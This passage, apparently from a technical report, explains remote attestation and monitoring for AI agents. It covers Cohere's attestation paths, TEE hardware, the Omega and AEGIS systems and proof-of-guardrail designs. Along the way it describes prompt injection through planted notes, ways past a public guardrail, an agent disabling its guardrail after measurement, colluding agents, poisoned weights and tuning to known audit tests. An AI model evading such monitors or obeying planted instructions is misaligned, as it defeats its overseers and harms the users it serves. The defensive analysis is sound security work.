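RFC 9334 defines separate roles because different companies often fill them. In the refund example, the rented server is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier checks this evidence and issues an attestation result. The payment service is the relying party, which uses the result to decide whether to accept requests. AMD is an endorser because it vouches for the chip's ability to produce accurate evidence.

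Somebody also has to supply the reference values, which are the measurements that approved components should produce. If the retailer supplies them, the payment service can confirm only that the retailer's server runs the software the retailer chose. To confirm that the software is any good, the payment service needs reference values from someone who has reviewed it.

The messages can travel in two patterns:

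```
passport:          server → verifier → server → payment service
background check:  server → payment service → verifier → payment service
```

In the passport pattern, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the payment service, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. The server can show the same result to several services. In the background-check pattern, the server gives its evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might contact an applicant's former employers.

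With a passport, the payment service only has to check the verifier's signature and apply its own rules, but it won't learn of a change on the server until the server needs a new passport. A background check can use evidence produced for the current request, but the verifier must be available each time, and the check may expose details of the server to the payment service. One variation puts the verifier and the relying party on the same machine, so no outside company sees the evidence.

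### Cohere's two paths

The AI company Cohere uses both patterns in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs its language models inside protected hardware. The service's documentation, *Remote Attestation*, describes how a customer can check the deployment before sending it any data. The customer runs a proxy program that performs the checks and encrypts the requests.

On AMD servers, Cohere uses a background check:

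1. The deployment creates an encryption key pair inside its protected memory.
2. The customer's proxy sends a nonce.
3. The deployment returns its evidence and its public key, which the evidence covers.
4. The proxy checks the processor's evidence against AMD's certificates. It sends the evidence about the graphics processor (GPU) to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed verdict.
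5. The proxy compares the measurements with an approved policy. If they match, it encrypts the customer's request to the deployment's key.

The proxy is therefore both verifier and relying party, except that NVIDIA does part of the verification for the GPU.

On Intel servers, Cohere uses the passport model. The deployment sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. If the evidence matches the registered policy, Intel issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the measurements and the link to the encryption key before it sends any data.

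As Cohere claims, these arrangements largely spare customers from taking its word for what is running, but both paths still require trust in someone. On the AMD path, Cohere's own proxy makes the decision, so a cautious customer has to examine the proxy too. On the Intel path, Intel both makes the processor and judges the evidence. Intel offers customers proof that its verification service runs unmodified code, but that proof also comes from Intel hardware.

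The documentation's further claim that the result reflects the environment's current state is too strong. The nonces and short-lived tokens keep the evidence recent, and some registers can record software that loads later. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in a program already in memory may leave every register unchanged.

### What each kind of hardware measures

The hardware options differ in how much they protect. More protected software means more code that the retailer has to trust.

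| Hardware | What it isolates | What the measurement covers | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM with measured boot | Its own keys and registers, but not the software it records | Firmware, bootloader and kernel, plus later programs if the kernel records them | The chip's maker, the first code to run, and whoever can control the machine afterwards |
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | The code and data first loaded into that part | Intel and the protected code |
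| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its initial memory, which may hold only the virtual firmware | AMD, all the software inside and whoever has physical access |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its initial firmware, then boot components and later events in separate registers | Intel, all the software inside and whoever has physical access |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The realm's initial contents | The chip's maker, its firmware and all the software in the realm |
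| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | GPU memory and computation | GPU firmware, driver and security settings | NVIDIA and the protected environment on the main processor |

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip on a computer's motherboard. It has the extend-only registers described earlier and signs their values, but other components have to send it the hashes. A TPM doesn't encrypt the computer's memory, so an administrator can boot the approved software, obtain a valid report and then read customers' addresses from memory.

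Measured boot records a hash of the software a machine starts but doesn't block any of it, so the verifier has to decide whether to trust the machine. Secure boot, which is easily confused with measured boot, blocks software that lacks an accepted signature. A machine can use both.

The Linux kernel can continue the record after startup through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs and kernel extensions before they run. If an intruder later starts a new malicious program, a newly requested report would reveal it, provided that the kernel has not been compromised.

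Intel's SGX protects a section of one application, called an enclave, even from the operating system. The retailer could put only the refund rules and the payment credential in an enclave, so a flaw in the email software would not expose them directly. To use an enclave this way, developers have to split up the application. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) considers confidential virtual machines better suited to moving an entire agent service without redesigning it, though these machines place more code inside the protected boundary.

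SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA all provide confidential virtual machines. They are designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor, but Asad and colleagues point out that this doesn't eliminate reliance on the cloud company. The company usually has physical possession of the server, and SEV-SNP's design assumes that nobody attacks the running hardware with special equipment. The retailer therefore still has to trust the company's data-centre security, though not its software or administrators. SEV-SNP also doesn't guarantee that the support program keeps running, because the company can switch it off at any time.

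Intel's TDX records measurements in one register for the virtual machine's initial firmware and configuration and in four others that software can extend later (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). These four typically record firmware data, the operating system, the boot settings and events after startup. A special SGX enclave signs the report, so anyone verifying a TDX report also depends on SGX.

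GPUs need separate evidence because large language models usually run on them, which takes the model's weights and the customer's messages out of the main processor's protected memory. Protecting only the main processor would leave this data exposed, so Cohere checks both processors. The GPU evidence shows that the device is genuine, that debugging is off and that its confidential mode is active. It doesn't identify the language model. Whether any measurement can cover an agent's model, prompts and tools depends on what the surrounding software records.

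### Four levels of attestation

A cloud company can advertise attestation even if its reports cover only the processor and its firmware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, citing *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, 2024). The paper's system, 2cVM, lets organisations that distrust one another process data in the same virtual machine, so they need to know exactly which code is inside it.

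| Level | What the evidence identifies | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The processor and its security hardware | The server has a genuine AMD chip |
| AL2 | The firmware that protects and starts the virtual machine | The chip and the virtual machine start with known firmware |
| AL3 | The virtual machine's kernel | The approved version of Linux started |
| AL4 | System services, libraries and applications | The approved support program started |

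Suppose one virtual machine runs the approved support program, and another runs the version that copies addresses to an outside server. Both use the same AMD chip model, firmware and kernel. They pass the first three levels with identical measurements, and only the fourth can distinguish them.

According to Thijsman and colleagues, basic deployments focus on AL1 and AL2 and cover only the initial launch. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) also treats verifying the server and verifying the application's identity as separate steps in adoption.

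Eisoldt and colleagues found this gap when they examined offerings from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's firmware for SEV-SNP was open source, so customers could reproduce its measurement. But the report covered nothing above the firmware, and the measurement stayed the same when the researchers changed the secure-boot settings. Amazon also modified each customer's disk image with a closed-source tool before launch, and the customer couldn't retrieve the modified image to hash it.

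Microsoft's customers couldn't reproduce even the firmware's measurement, because the firmware and a layer beneath the customer's operating system were closed source. That layer requested the hardware report when the machine started and stored it, so a customer couldn't add a nonce to it later. A separate Microsoft service accepted a nonce, but this showed only that the service's token was new.

These findings date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their products since. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, still show uneven coverage. Every cloud compared could show that it used a confidential-computing processor, but coverage of virtual TPMs varied, and the state of secure boot and storage encryption was unknown.

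### Extending the chain to the application

Engineers can cover the higher levels by having each measured component verify the next. SEV-SNP systems can do this for the kernel with measured direct boot. The hypervisor writes the hashes of the kernel, its startup files and its settings into a table in the virtual firmware. The chip measures the firmware, including the table. When the firmware starts, it hashes the actual files and compares the results with the hashes in the table.

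An untrusted hypervisor can write the table because the verifier needs to trust only the firmware, which compares the kernel with the hash in the table. If the hypervisor writes the hash of an altered kernel, the firmware's measurement changes and the verifier will notice. If it writes the approved hash but supplies an altered kernel, the firmware detects the mismatch.

A similar method covers the disk. The builder hashes every block, then hashes those hashes in groups until one value, the root hash, remains. If the measured boot settings include the root hash, the kernel can check each block when reading it. That single measured value then covers the support program and every other file on the disk. The disk has to be read-only, so data that changes, such as customers' tickets, needs other protection.

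A virtual TPM can record software that loads later. Cloud companies often run virtual TPMs outside the customer's protected memory, so the customer has to trust the company again. Narayanan and colleagues instead put one inside the protected virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the customer's kernel, so neither the hypervisor nor a compromised kernel can rewrite its registers. AMD's report includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, which connects the virtual TPM's signatures to the hardware. The virtual TPM creates new keys at each start, so the cloud company has no stored state to steal or roll back.

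### Turning a hash into something a person can judge

The verifier can't tell from the value e47a alone what the support program does. It needs a reference value to compare it with, which someone has to calculate before the machine starts. The tool sev-snp-measure calculates the expected SEV-SNP measurement from the firmware, the kernel, its startup files and settings, and the number of virtual processors. The same software can therefore need a different reference value on a virtual machine with more processors.

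If the developer publishes only the reference value, a match shows that the server is running the developer's program, but not what that program does. A reproducible build lets other people check what it does. The developer publishes the source code and build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets a byte-for-byte identical file. An independent reviewer can then read the code, build it and check that its hash matches the reference value.

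Reproducing a build exactly takes effort. Asad and colleagues list common causes of failure, such as a compiler that produces slightly different output each time, a library whose version the developer didn't fix, or a timestamp in the finished file. So a mismatch may mean only that two people built the same source on different days.

Signed provenance helps when some customers cannot rebuild the software. The build system signs a record of the source and procedure that produced a file. A customer can check this signature quickly, but must trust that the build system did what it recorded. An intruder who controls the build system can sign a record for altered software.

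A public transparency log makes it harder to swap in altered software unnoticed. New entries go at the end, and cryptographic links between entries reveal attempts to rewrite old ones. Cohere publishes its approved measurements as signed releases, and the proxy on the AMD path installs a release only after checking that its signature comes from the expected release process and is recorded in Rekor, a public log. If Cohere gave one customer a policy that accepts altered software, it would leave an entry that others could find. Someone still has to check the log for bad releases, because the log doesn't reject them.

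Cohere says that its software is open source and reproducible, so outsiders can match its measurements to source code. In Microsoft's confidential containers, Eisoldt and colleagues explain, the customer writes a policy for which containers may run, and the hardware report includes the policy's hash. But the program that enforces the policy inside the virtual machine is closed source, so the customer can verify that the machine received the right policy but not that the program enforces it.

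Verifiers can also approve signers instead of individual hashes. The owner of a SEV-SNP virtual machine can sign its expected measurement before launch. The chip compares this with the actual measurement and does not start the machine if they differ. With an ordinary report, the verifier learns of altered software only after it has run. Later reports include a hash of the owner's signing key, so a verifier can accept any version that this owner approved. Approving signers saves work when software changes often, but the verifier may accept an old, flawed version that the owner signed.

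Publishing the source doesn't guarantee that anyone has read it carefully. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) proposes increasing levels of openness that also hold reviewers accountable, because attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. For the retailer, the most useful reference value would come with the name of whoever reviewed the refund code and a record of what they checked.

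### What a successful check establishes

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that help to assess grant applications. The verifier checks that the signature chain is valid, the measurement matches and the nonce is fresh. Bicakci claims that attestation can show that the approved model processed an unmodified application and that nobody altered the result, but stresses that it can't certify that the assessment is good. An ordinary attestation report describes only how the protected environment started, so the design adds a signed record that links hashes of the application to the model's measurement and to the output. The protected environment signs the output, but software outside it calculates the hashes of the application, so that software needs checking too.

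If all the checks succeed for the support program, including the link to its encryption key, the payment service can conclude:

A successful attestation shows that, after the verifier issued its nonce, a genuine chip of the expected type signed evidence that the environment holding a particular private key had started with the approved versions of every component the measurement covers. This conclusion assumes that the manufacturer's signing keys are secret and its hardware and firmware work as designed, that nobody has physically tampered with the running machine, and that the hash and signature methods are secure. It also assumes that each stage measured the next one correctly before starting it, that the private key has never left the environment, and that the verifier is honest and used the right root key, revocation list and reference values.

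## Can a whole agent be attested, and what stays unproved?

A matching hash for the support program leaves much of the agent unidentified. The program sends text to a language model and runs the tools the model calls, but the model's weights, instructions and input text have more influence on whether the agent requests a refund. A machine can hash the parts that exist before the agent starts, and a verifier can compare those hashes with approved values, but other parts appear only while the agent is running.

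### What determines an agent's behaviour

| Part | In the retailer's agent | When it takes its final form | What a hash can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | The host, which calls the model and the tools | Before the start | The approved build started |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the language model | Before the start, if the retailer runs the model itself | The approved model loaded |
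| Adapters | A small file that tunes the model for complaints | Before the start | The approved adapter loaded |
| System prompt | The retailer's standing instructions to the model | Before the start, except for details such as the customer's name | The approved template loaded |
| Tool code | The programs behind `read_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email` | Before the start, unless another company runs the tool | The approved build started, for tools on the retailer's machines |
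| Tool descriptions | The text that tells the model what each tool does | When the agent connects to the tool | The text matches the version the retailer reviewed |
| Policy | The rules for refunds | Before the start, until somebody edits them | The approved rules were in force |
| Memory | Notes from earlier tickets | Changes during work | Which notes the agent had |
| Retrieved text | Order records, emails and delivery notes | Changes with almost every tool call | Which text the agent read |

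A computer can hash a delivery note as easily as it can hash a program, but nobody can approve the note's hash in advance because the customer hasn't written the note yet. Hashes of memory and retrieved text can thus help an investigator establish afterwards what the agent read, but they don't help a verifier decide beforehand whether to trust the agent.

The model treats tool descriptions as instructions, but they are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. A tool's server can send a new description at any time. The host can hash each description when it connects to the server and refuse any that the retailer hasn't reviewed.

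Memory is harder to attest because it grows. Forough and colleagues point out that agents accumulate conversation histories, searchable document stores and records of past sessions without a clear limit. An agent that started with approved parts in January may depend on thousands of unreviewed notes by March.

### When another company runs the model

Many agents reach their model through another company's API, so the retailer can't hash the weights. The retailer can still attest the host, whose code determines which address it contacts, what it sends, and how it checks the server's identity.

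Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, worked this way with agents that used GPT-5.1 through an external API. Anyone could read their attested program to see which services it called. The program could also require a particular certificate for each service, which would stop an intruder on the network from substituting another server. They leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the services themselves.

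This evidence can show that a reply came from the model company's genuine server, but not which model wrote it. The company could update the weights, add hidden instructions or send some requests to a cheaper model, and the host's attestation would look the same. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for programs that fetch data from the web. Such a program can prove that it took a weather report from a named site, but not that the report is correct. The paper adds that a source's reputation is often a good guide to its data. A retailer that uses an outside model has to rely on the model company's reputation in the same way.

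The gap narrows if the model company attests its own service, as Cohere does. The host can then check the service's evidence before sending the complaint, and include the result in the evidence it gives the payment service.

### One combined hash or a hash for each part

Now suppose that the retailer runs the model itself. It has approved three models, four system prompts, six builds of its tools and five policies, and it allows any combination of them. If the machine hashes the four parts together, the verifier needs a reference value for every combination. If the machine hashes them separately, the verifier needs one for each version:

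```
together:     3 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 360 reference values
separately:   3 + 4 + 6 + 5 =  18 reference values
```

A fifth prompt would add 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 combined values but only one separate value. Separate hashes also show which part changed, whereas a mismatch in a combined hash might come from any of the four parts.

In layered measurement, the machine hashes each part of the agent separately and signs a list of the hashes. When the retailer edits a prompt, the machine hashes only the prompt and reuses the other hashes. This saves time because a model's weights can fill many gigabytes.

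The signature has to cover the whole list and the verifier's nonce. If the machine signed each hash separately, an intruder could combine evidence of the approved policy on one server with evidence of the approved model on another.

A verifier that checks each part against the 18 values will also accept all 360 combinations, including any that nobody has tested. Suppose one policy expresses the €200 limit as 20,000 cents, and an older build of the refund tool reads amounts in euros. The retailer has approved both, but together they permit a refund of €20,000. The verifier therefore needs rules about which versions can be used together, as well as a list of acceptable parts.

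### Omega's architecture

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that applies layered measurement to agents on rented servers. Omega's design covers the agent's code, model, adapters and policies, along with each request and its result.

The obvious way to protect several agents is to give each one its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues found this slow and wasteful. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them on one server. Omega instead puts many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to separate them from the software that supervises them:

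| Privilege level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the highest | A small trusted monitor | Keeps the virtual TPM and sets what the lower levels can access |
| 1 | The platform and the orchestrator | Starts agents, checks their calls, stores their memory and connects to the GPU |
| 2 | The agents and the language-model service | Work on users' requests |

Each agent has its own area of memory and no direct connection to the network. It can use a tool or contact another agent only through the orchestrator, which acts as the enforcement point. The developer writes rules in a small policy language, and Omega translates them into Rego. A rule can restrict a tool's arguments, limit the number of calls or require the user's permission. The agent cannot read or change the rules.

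The model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, and an encrypted channel connects the GPU to the main processor. Omega also encrypts the agents' long-term memory and numbers every entry, so it can detect when the cloud company alters the memory or restores an old copy.

### Differential attestation, step by step

Omega measures the platform once, measures each application when a user first needs it, and then hashes only what is new in each request. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. It works as follows:

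1. When the virtual machine launches, the AMD chip measures the trusted monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. The virtual TPM records a hash of each, and the boot stops if a hash differs from the reference value stored in the monitor.
2. The platform checks the GPU's evidence and keeps the GPU's report.
3. A new user sends a nonce. The platform creates a key pair and asks the AMD chip for a signed report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the public key.
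4. The user checks both reports and the virtual TPM's measurements. The user and the platform then agree on a shared key, which encrypts all later requests. Each user does this only once.
5. The user sends a request with a policy and a new nonce. If nobody has used the application before, Omega fetches the agent's code, model, adapters and policy from a registry, hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
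6. The agent does its work. Omega hashes the request, the user's policy and the result, combines these with the stored hashes and the nonce, and returns the report with the result.

In simplified form, the final report contains:

```
stored:   H(agent code), H(model), H(adapters), H(agent policy)
new:      H(request), H(user policy), H(result), nonce
```

If the retailer ran its support agent on Omega, the second ticket of the day would need only the new values. Each report would link the answer a customer received to the model, the policy and the complaint that produced it.

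The same research group had tried this method on cloud programs that run for a fraction of a second. In *Confidential Serverless Computing*, Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that measuring a complete operating-system kernel took up to 1.1 seconds. Reusing earlier measurements reduced this to about 0.25 milliseconds.

In Omega, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, while the request and result added about 0.2 seconds. Suppose the retailer handles 100 tickets, and reuse removes the whole cost of repeating the first three steps:

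```
repeat everything:   100 × (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2) = 2,570 seconds
reuse the hashes:    8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 100 × 0.2   = 45.5 seconds
```

Attestation for the whole batch would take less than a minute instead of about 43 minutes.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, software that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They proved that, in a model where the attacker controls the network, a user who accepts the platform's evidence has a private channel to a genuine Omega system, and that a user who accepts a final report has a result that such a system computed with the requested parts. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are sound and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers only the protocol's design, so it can't rule out mistakes in the software that implements it.

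### What Omega's tests support

In these tests, Bodea and colleagues ran the prototype without the three privilege levels or the trusted boot of step 1, so it lacked the isolation that should stop a compromised agent from tampering with its supervisor. They estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but this doesn't show how strong the isolation would be.

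On WebArena, a benchmark of agent tasks on realistic websites, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per step than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent. It was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter form of separation without hardware protection. These figures exclude hashing time. The claim in the paper's introduction that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems is too generous for this test. The memory saving is clearer, since Omega needed less than a tenth as much memory as separate confidential virtual machines.

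Bodea and colleagues also tested five kinds of prompt injection, such as planted text that tells an agent to email a secret key to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. But they had written a policy for each attack and used simulated tools, and in one of the five cases the protection was to ask the user to confirm every transfer. The result shows that the orchestrator can enforce a suitable rule, but it is little evidence of protection against attacks that the author of the rules didn't foresee.

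The planted text also distracted agents from their work. With GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal conditions and 71.2% after the attack. The policy raised the latter figure only to 81%, because refusing a bad call doesn't guarantee the model will return to the user's task.

The paper lists attestation of outside tools and tool servers among its defences, but its protocol doesn't describe how to measure them. It's unclear, for example, how Omega would measure another company's payment service. The tests also excluded attacks through altered tools, on the grounds that the design prevents them.

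### Proving that a safety check ran

A developer may want to prove one fact about an agent while keeping the rest secret. Suppose a developer whom users don't know runs a financial news bot and claims that a well-known guardrail, or safety program, checks every reply. Users can't tell whether the guardrail runs, and the developer doesn't want to publish the bot's prompt.

Jin and colleagues put the guardrail in a public wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. A protected environment measures the wrapper when it starts, and only then does the developer load the private agent into it. For each reply, the hardware or cloud platform signs a document that contains:

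```
measurement of the wrapper and guardrail
H(user's message, reply)
```

A user can build the wrapper from its source code, calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the document. The hash of the message and the reply shows that the document belongs to this exchange. The agent's prompt and code are not in the measurement, so they remain secret.

Jin and colleagues ran their tests using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and sends messages on its owner's behalf, in a protected environment called AWS Nitro Enclaves. Amazon's own virtualisation software measures the code there, so users have to trust Amazon. The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the reply in 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

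Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer in the protected environment. In one set of tests, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing a document took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a typical ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over a 30-day month. The protected environment needs a larger machine because the whole runtime has to fit in memory. A business that already uses a large server would probably see a much smaller increase in cost.

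Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages in the tests, so a user could receive a valid proof along with a harmful reply. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it might also switch off the guardrail after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts, which can't execute as programs.

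The tests also did not measure the weights of Llama Guard 3, the language model that produced the safety judgements. The wrapper called the model through an external interface, and the measurement covered the code that made the call.

### Approved code and acceptable behaviour

Attestation confirms that a machine loaded the parts somebody approved, but those parts may be faulty. Suppose a programmer mistypes the refund limit as €2,000 instead of €200, and the reviewer misses the error. The retailer then records the hash of the faulty policy as its reference value. Every later attestation check will succeed, and the agent will be able to refund up to €2,000.

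Another reviewer might spot a wrong number in a short policy, but nobody can check a model's weights by reading them. Forough and colleagues note that a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned will still pass attestation, because the poisoning happened before anyone measured the model. The retailer has to look for such problems by testing the model and checking where its training data came from.

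An agent whose parts are all sound can still act on a planted delivery note. On Omega, the final report would include a hash of the customer's request, and the log would record the agent's tool calls. An investigator could use these records to help reconstruct the attack, but only after the payment service has sent the money. Attesting the tool that supplied the note wouldn't prevent the attack either, because a genuine order database can return a hostile customer's text.

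The problem grows when one agent passes work to another. Forough and colleagues explain that attestation can establish which code runs at each step, but not whether the agents are still following the user's original intention. If the support agent asks a second agent to "resolve the matter generously", the second agent could send a refund that the customer never requested, even though both are running approved code.

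Measurements made at startup don't reveal a later takeover. Omega has the same limit, because its design assumes that a component that has passed the check will keep behaving as measured. Restarting the agent from a clean copy every night would limit the damage to a day, but only if the intruder left nothing in the agent's memory. Omega encrypts that memory, but if the agent itself saved an instruction after reading a planted note, the instruction would still be there after the restart.

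### Secret code and audits tied to a hash

Publishing the source code would let outsiders check what a hash stands for, but companies often consider their prompts and code valuable property. If the support program stays secret, the payment service can tell from its hash only that the same program is running today as yesterday.

An audit inside a protected environment is a possible compromise. An auditor publishes a test program, and the environment runs it against the secret agent. The signed result contains:

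```
H(secret agent), H(test program), test results
```

The test might send the agent 500 refund requests, 100 of them above the limit, and record how many of those 100 it refuses. When the agent later goes into service, its attestation must contain the same H(secret agent) as in the test. The payment service can then verify that the running agent is the one that produced those results, although neither the payment service nor the auditor has seen the code.

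Jin and colleagues describe attestable audits, a 2025 system by Schnabl and colleagues that applies this idea to language models. It lets users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a particular audit. Jin and colleagues consider their own method more flexible because a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested without rerunning a full audit. But their method proves much less about the agent itself.

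The value of an audit depends on its tests. A developer who knows the 500 requests in advance can tune the agent to handle them well. Any edit to the secret code, even a spelling correction in the prompt, changes its hash, so the old audit no longer applies.

### Trust in the hardware

All of this evidence relies on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from current Intel and AMD protected environments, and that this also undermined attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, as SecurityWeek reported. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign a false report that passes the verifier's checks, so a valid signature is convincing only if the verifier also trusts whoever has access to the machine.

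AMD said it planned no mitigation because SEV-SNP isn't designed to withstand physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025), which added that there was no evidence of criminals using the technique. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as outside the scope of its protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a full repair would require changes to the processor, and that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. The payment service could therefore reasonably trust a server at a large cloud company more than one in a stranger's office, even if their reports look equally good.

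*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root attestation secret from an older generation of AMD server processors using software alone, without physical access. A verifier can refuse reports from that generation, but it can't guard against undisclosed thefts.

Protected environments can also leak information through timing and shared hardware. *TDXRay* (2026) notes that most deployments exclude such leaks from their threat model, leaving application developers to deal with them without practical tools.

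### Attesting what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting an agent's actions instead of its code. Its system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where scientists share storage and a scheduler assigns their jobs to machines. An agent there usually has all its user's permissions, including access to the user's other projects. If a planted instruction takes over the agent, ordinary monitoring may not detect that the agent is sending data out, because its credentials are still valid and its connection to the language model is encrypted.

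AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what its job requires. The profile covers the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, its time and memory limits, and the data it may share with other agents. A person can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task's description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an intruder can't substitute a more permissive one. Adapted to the support agent, a profile might look like this:

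```
job:        the ticket for order 4471
files:      read order 4471 only
network:    payment, email and model services only
data out:   at most 200 KB
```

While the agent works, a collector in the operating system kernel records which files it opens, how much data it reads and writes, which connections it makes and which programs it starts. Every second, AEGIS signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

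The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, they may be passing stolen data, even though each looks harmless on its own.

Li, Niu and colleagues tested four attacks on a real machine: planted instructions in shared research data, planted instructions in a temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. Detection typically took half a second with reports every second, and five seconds with reports every ten, because the researchers started each attack halfway between two reports. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time when it received reports every second. Recording the actions added more overhead, and the collector increased running time by 28% in tests that only read files.

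AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened. By the time it detected an attack, the agent had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little of a research dataset but enough for a password or card number. For a refund, half a second may be too late, so a check that holds the call until there is a decision suits payments better.

The test is also small, with only four attacks. In a controlled version, Li, Niu and colleagues removed specialised checks one at a time, and each removal let exactly one attack through. The attacks correspond closely to the checks, and a fifth kind might get past all of them. One check searches for known injection patterns, which an attacker can disguise, and AEGIS leaves it off by default. Without that check, AEGIS detected only three of the four attacks in the controlled version.

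AEGIS raised no alerts over 42 harmless actions in six workflows. If the actions were independent, this result would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At that rate, an agent that performs thousands of actions a day could trigger hundreds of alerts.

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. Li, Niu and colleagues don't describe a hardware key for signing the evidence, so an intruder who controls the kernel could make the collector falsely report harmless activity. Measured boot could show that the approved kernel and collector started, but it wouldn't reveal a later takeover.

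The profile also has to be right, because anything it permits counts as compliant. Li, Niu and colleagues recommend that a person review it where the stakes are high. For the support agent, even a careful profile would be too coarse, because the collector can detect a connection to the payment service but not the refund's amount or reason. If a planted note prompted an €80 refund on the assigned ticket, the refund would use an approved program, an approved address and very little data, so AEGIS would report that the agent had kept to its job.

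## How does an attestation result enter an access decision?

An attestation result affects access only when a service refuses a request because of it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a bank whose systems might refuse to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state. In attribute-based access control, the result supplies a few more attributes, such as the program's version and the time of the check. A rule can combine these with the order, the amount and the ticket.

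*Attestation-based Policy Enforcement for Remote Access* (Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues, 2004) applied the idea to employees who connected their laptops to a company's internal network. A password identified the employee, but a malicious program on the laptop could use the same connection. The paper therefore has the laptop's TPM sign a record containing the hash of every program loaded since the last restart. The company's server compares these hashes with about 25,000 known ones and rates the laptop's integrity as high, medium or low, or classes the laptop as untrusted. In one example, the rule for web traffic requires the employee to belong to a certain group and the laptop to have at least medium integrity (`MinClientIntegrity = Medium`). The group works like a role, and the integrity level is an attribute of the machine.

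A hash taken when a program loads can't reveal a later takeover, so Sailer and colleagues also lowered the rating of laptops running programs with known vulnerabilities. The retailer could likewise lower the rating of a build of its support program that turns out to have a flaw, perhaps letting it read orders but not issue refunds until someone installs the repaired version.

### From start-up to refund

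Suppose the support program runs in a TEE, and the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the payment service. The €80 refund then involves these steps:

1. At 10:05 the server starts and measures its software. The support program creates a key pair inside the TEE.
2. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip signs evidence that includes the nonce and a hash of the program's public key.
3. The verifier checks the evidence and signs an attestation result, which lists the build, the model, the time of the evidence and the key.
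4. An identity issuer checks the result and gives the program a workload identity for the same key. The identity lasts 15 minutes, and the program renews it as needed.
5. At 10:42 the model proposes the refund. The host signs the call with the private key and sends it to the gateway with the workload identity.
6. The gateway checks the signature, and the decision point applies the rule.

The retailer adds three conditions to its rule for small refunds:

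```
small_refund:  allow  if order.ticket = agent.assigned_ticket
                      and ticket.status = open
                      and refund.amount ≤ 200
                      and agent.build is in approved_builds
                      and agent.model is in approved_models
                      and now − agent.evidence_time ≤ 60 minutes
```

At 10:42 the evidence is 37 minutes old, so the decision point allows the refund. At 11:10 the evidence would be 65 minutes old, and the decision point would refuse the same refund until the server produced new evidence, even if the ticket were still open and the workload identity still valid.

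The rule has to use the time when the evidence was produced. If it used the time when the issuer last renewed the identity, a program could renew its identity every 15 minutes using one old result and always appear recently checked.

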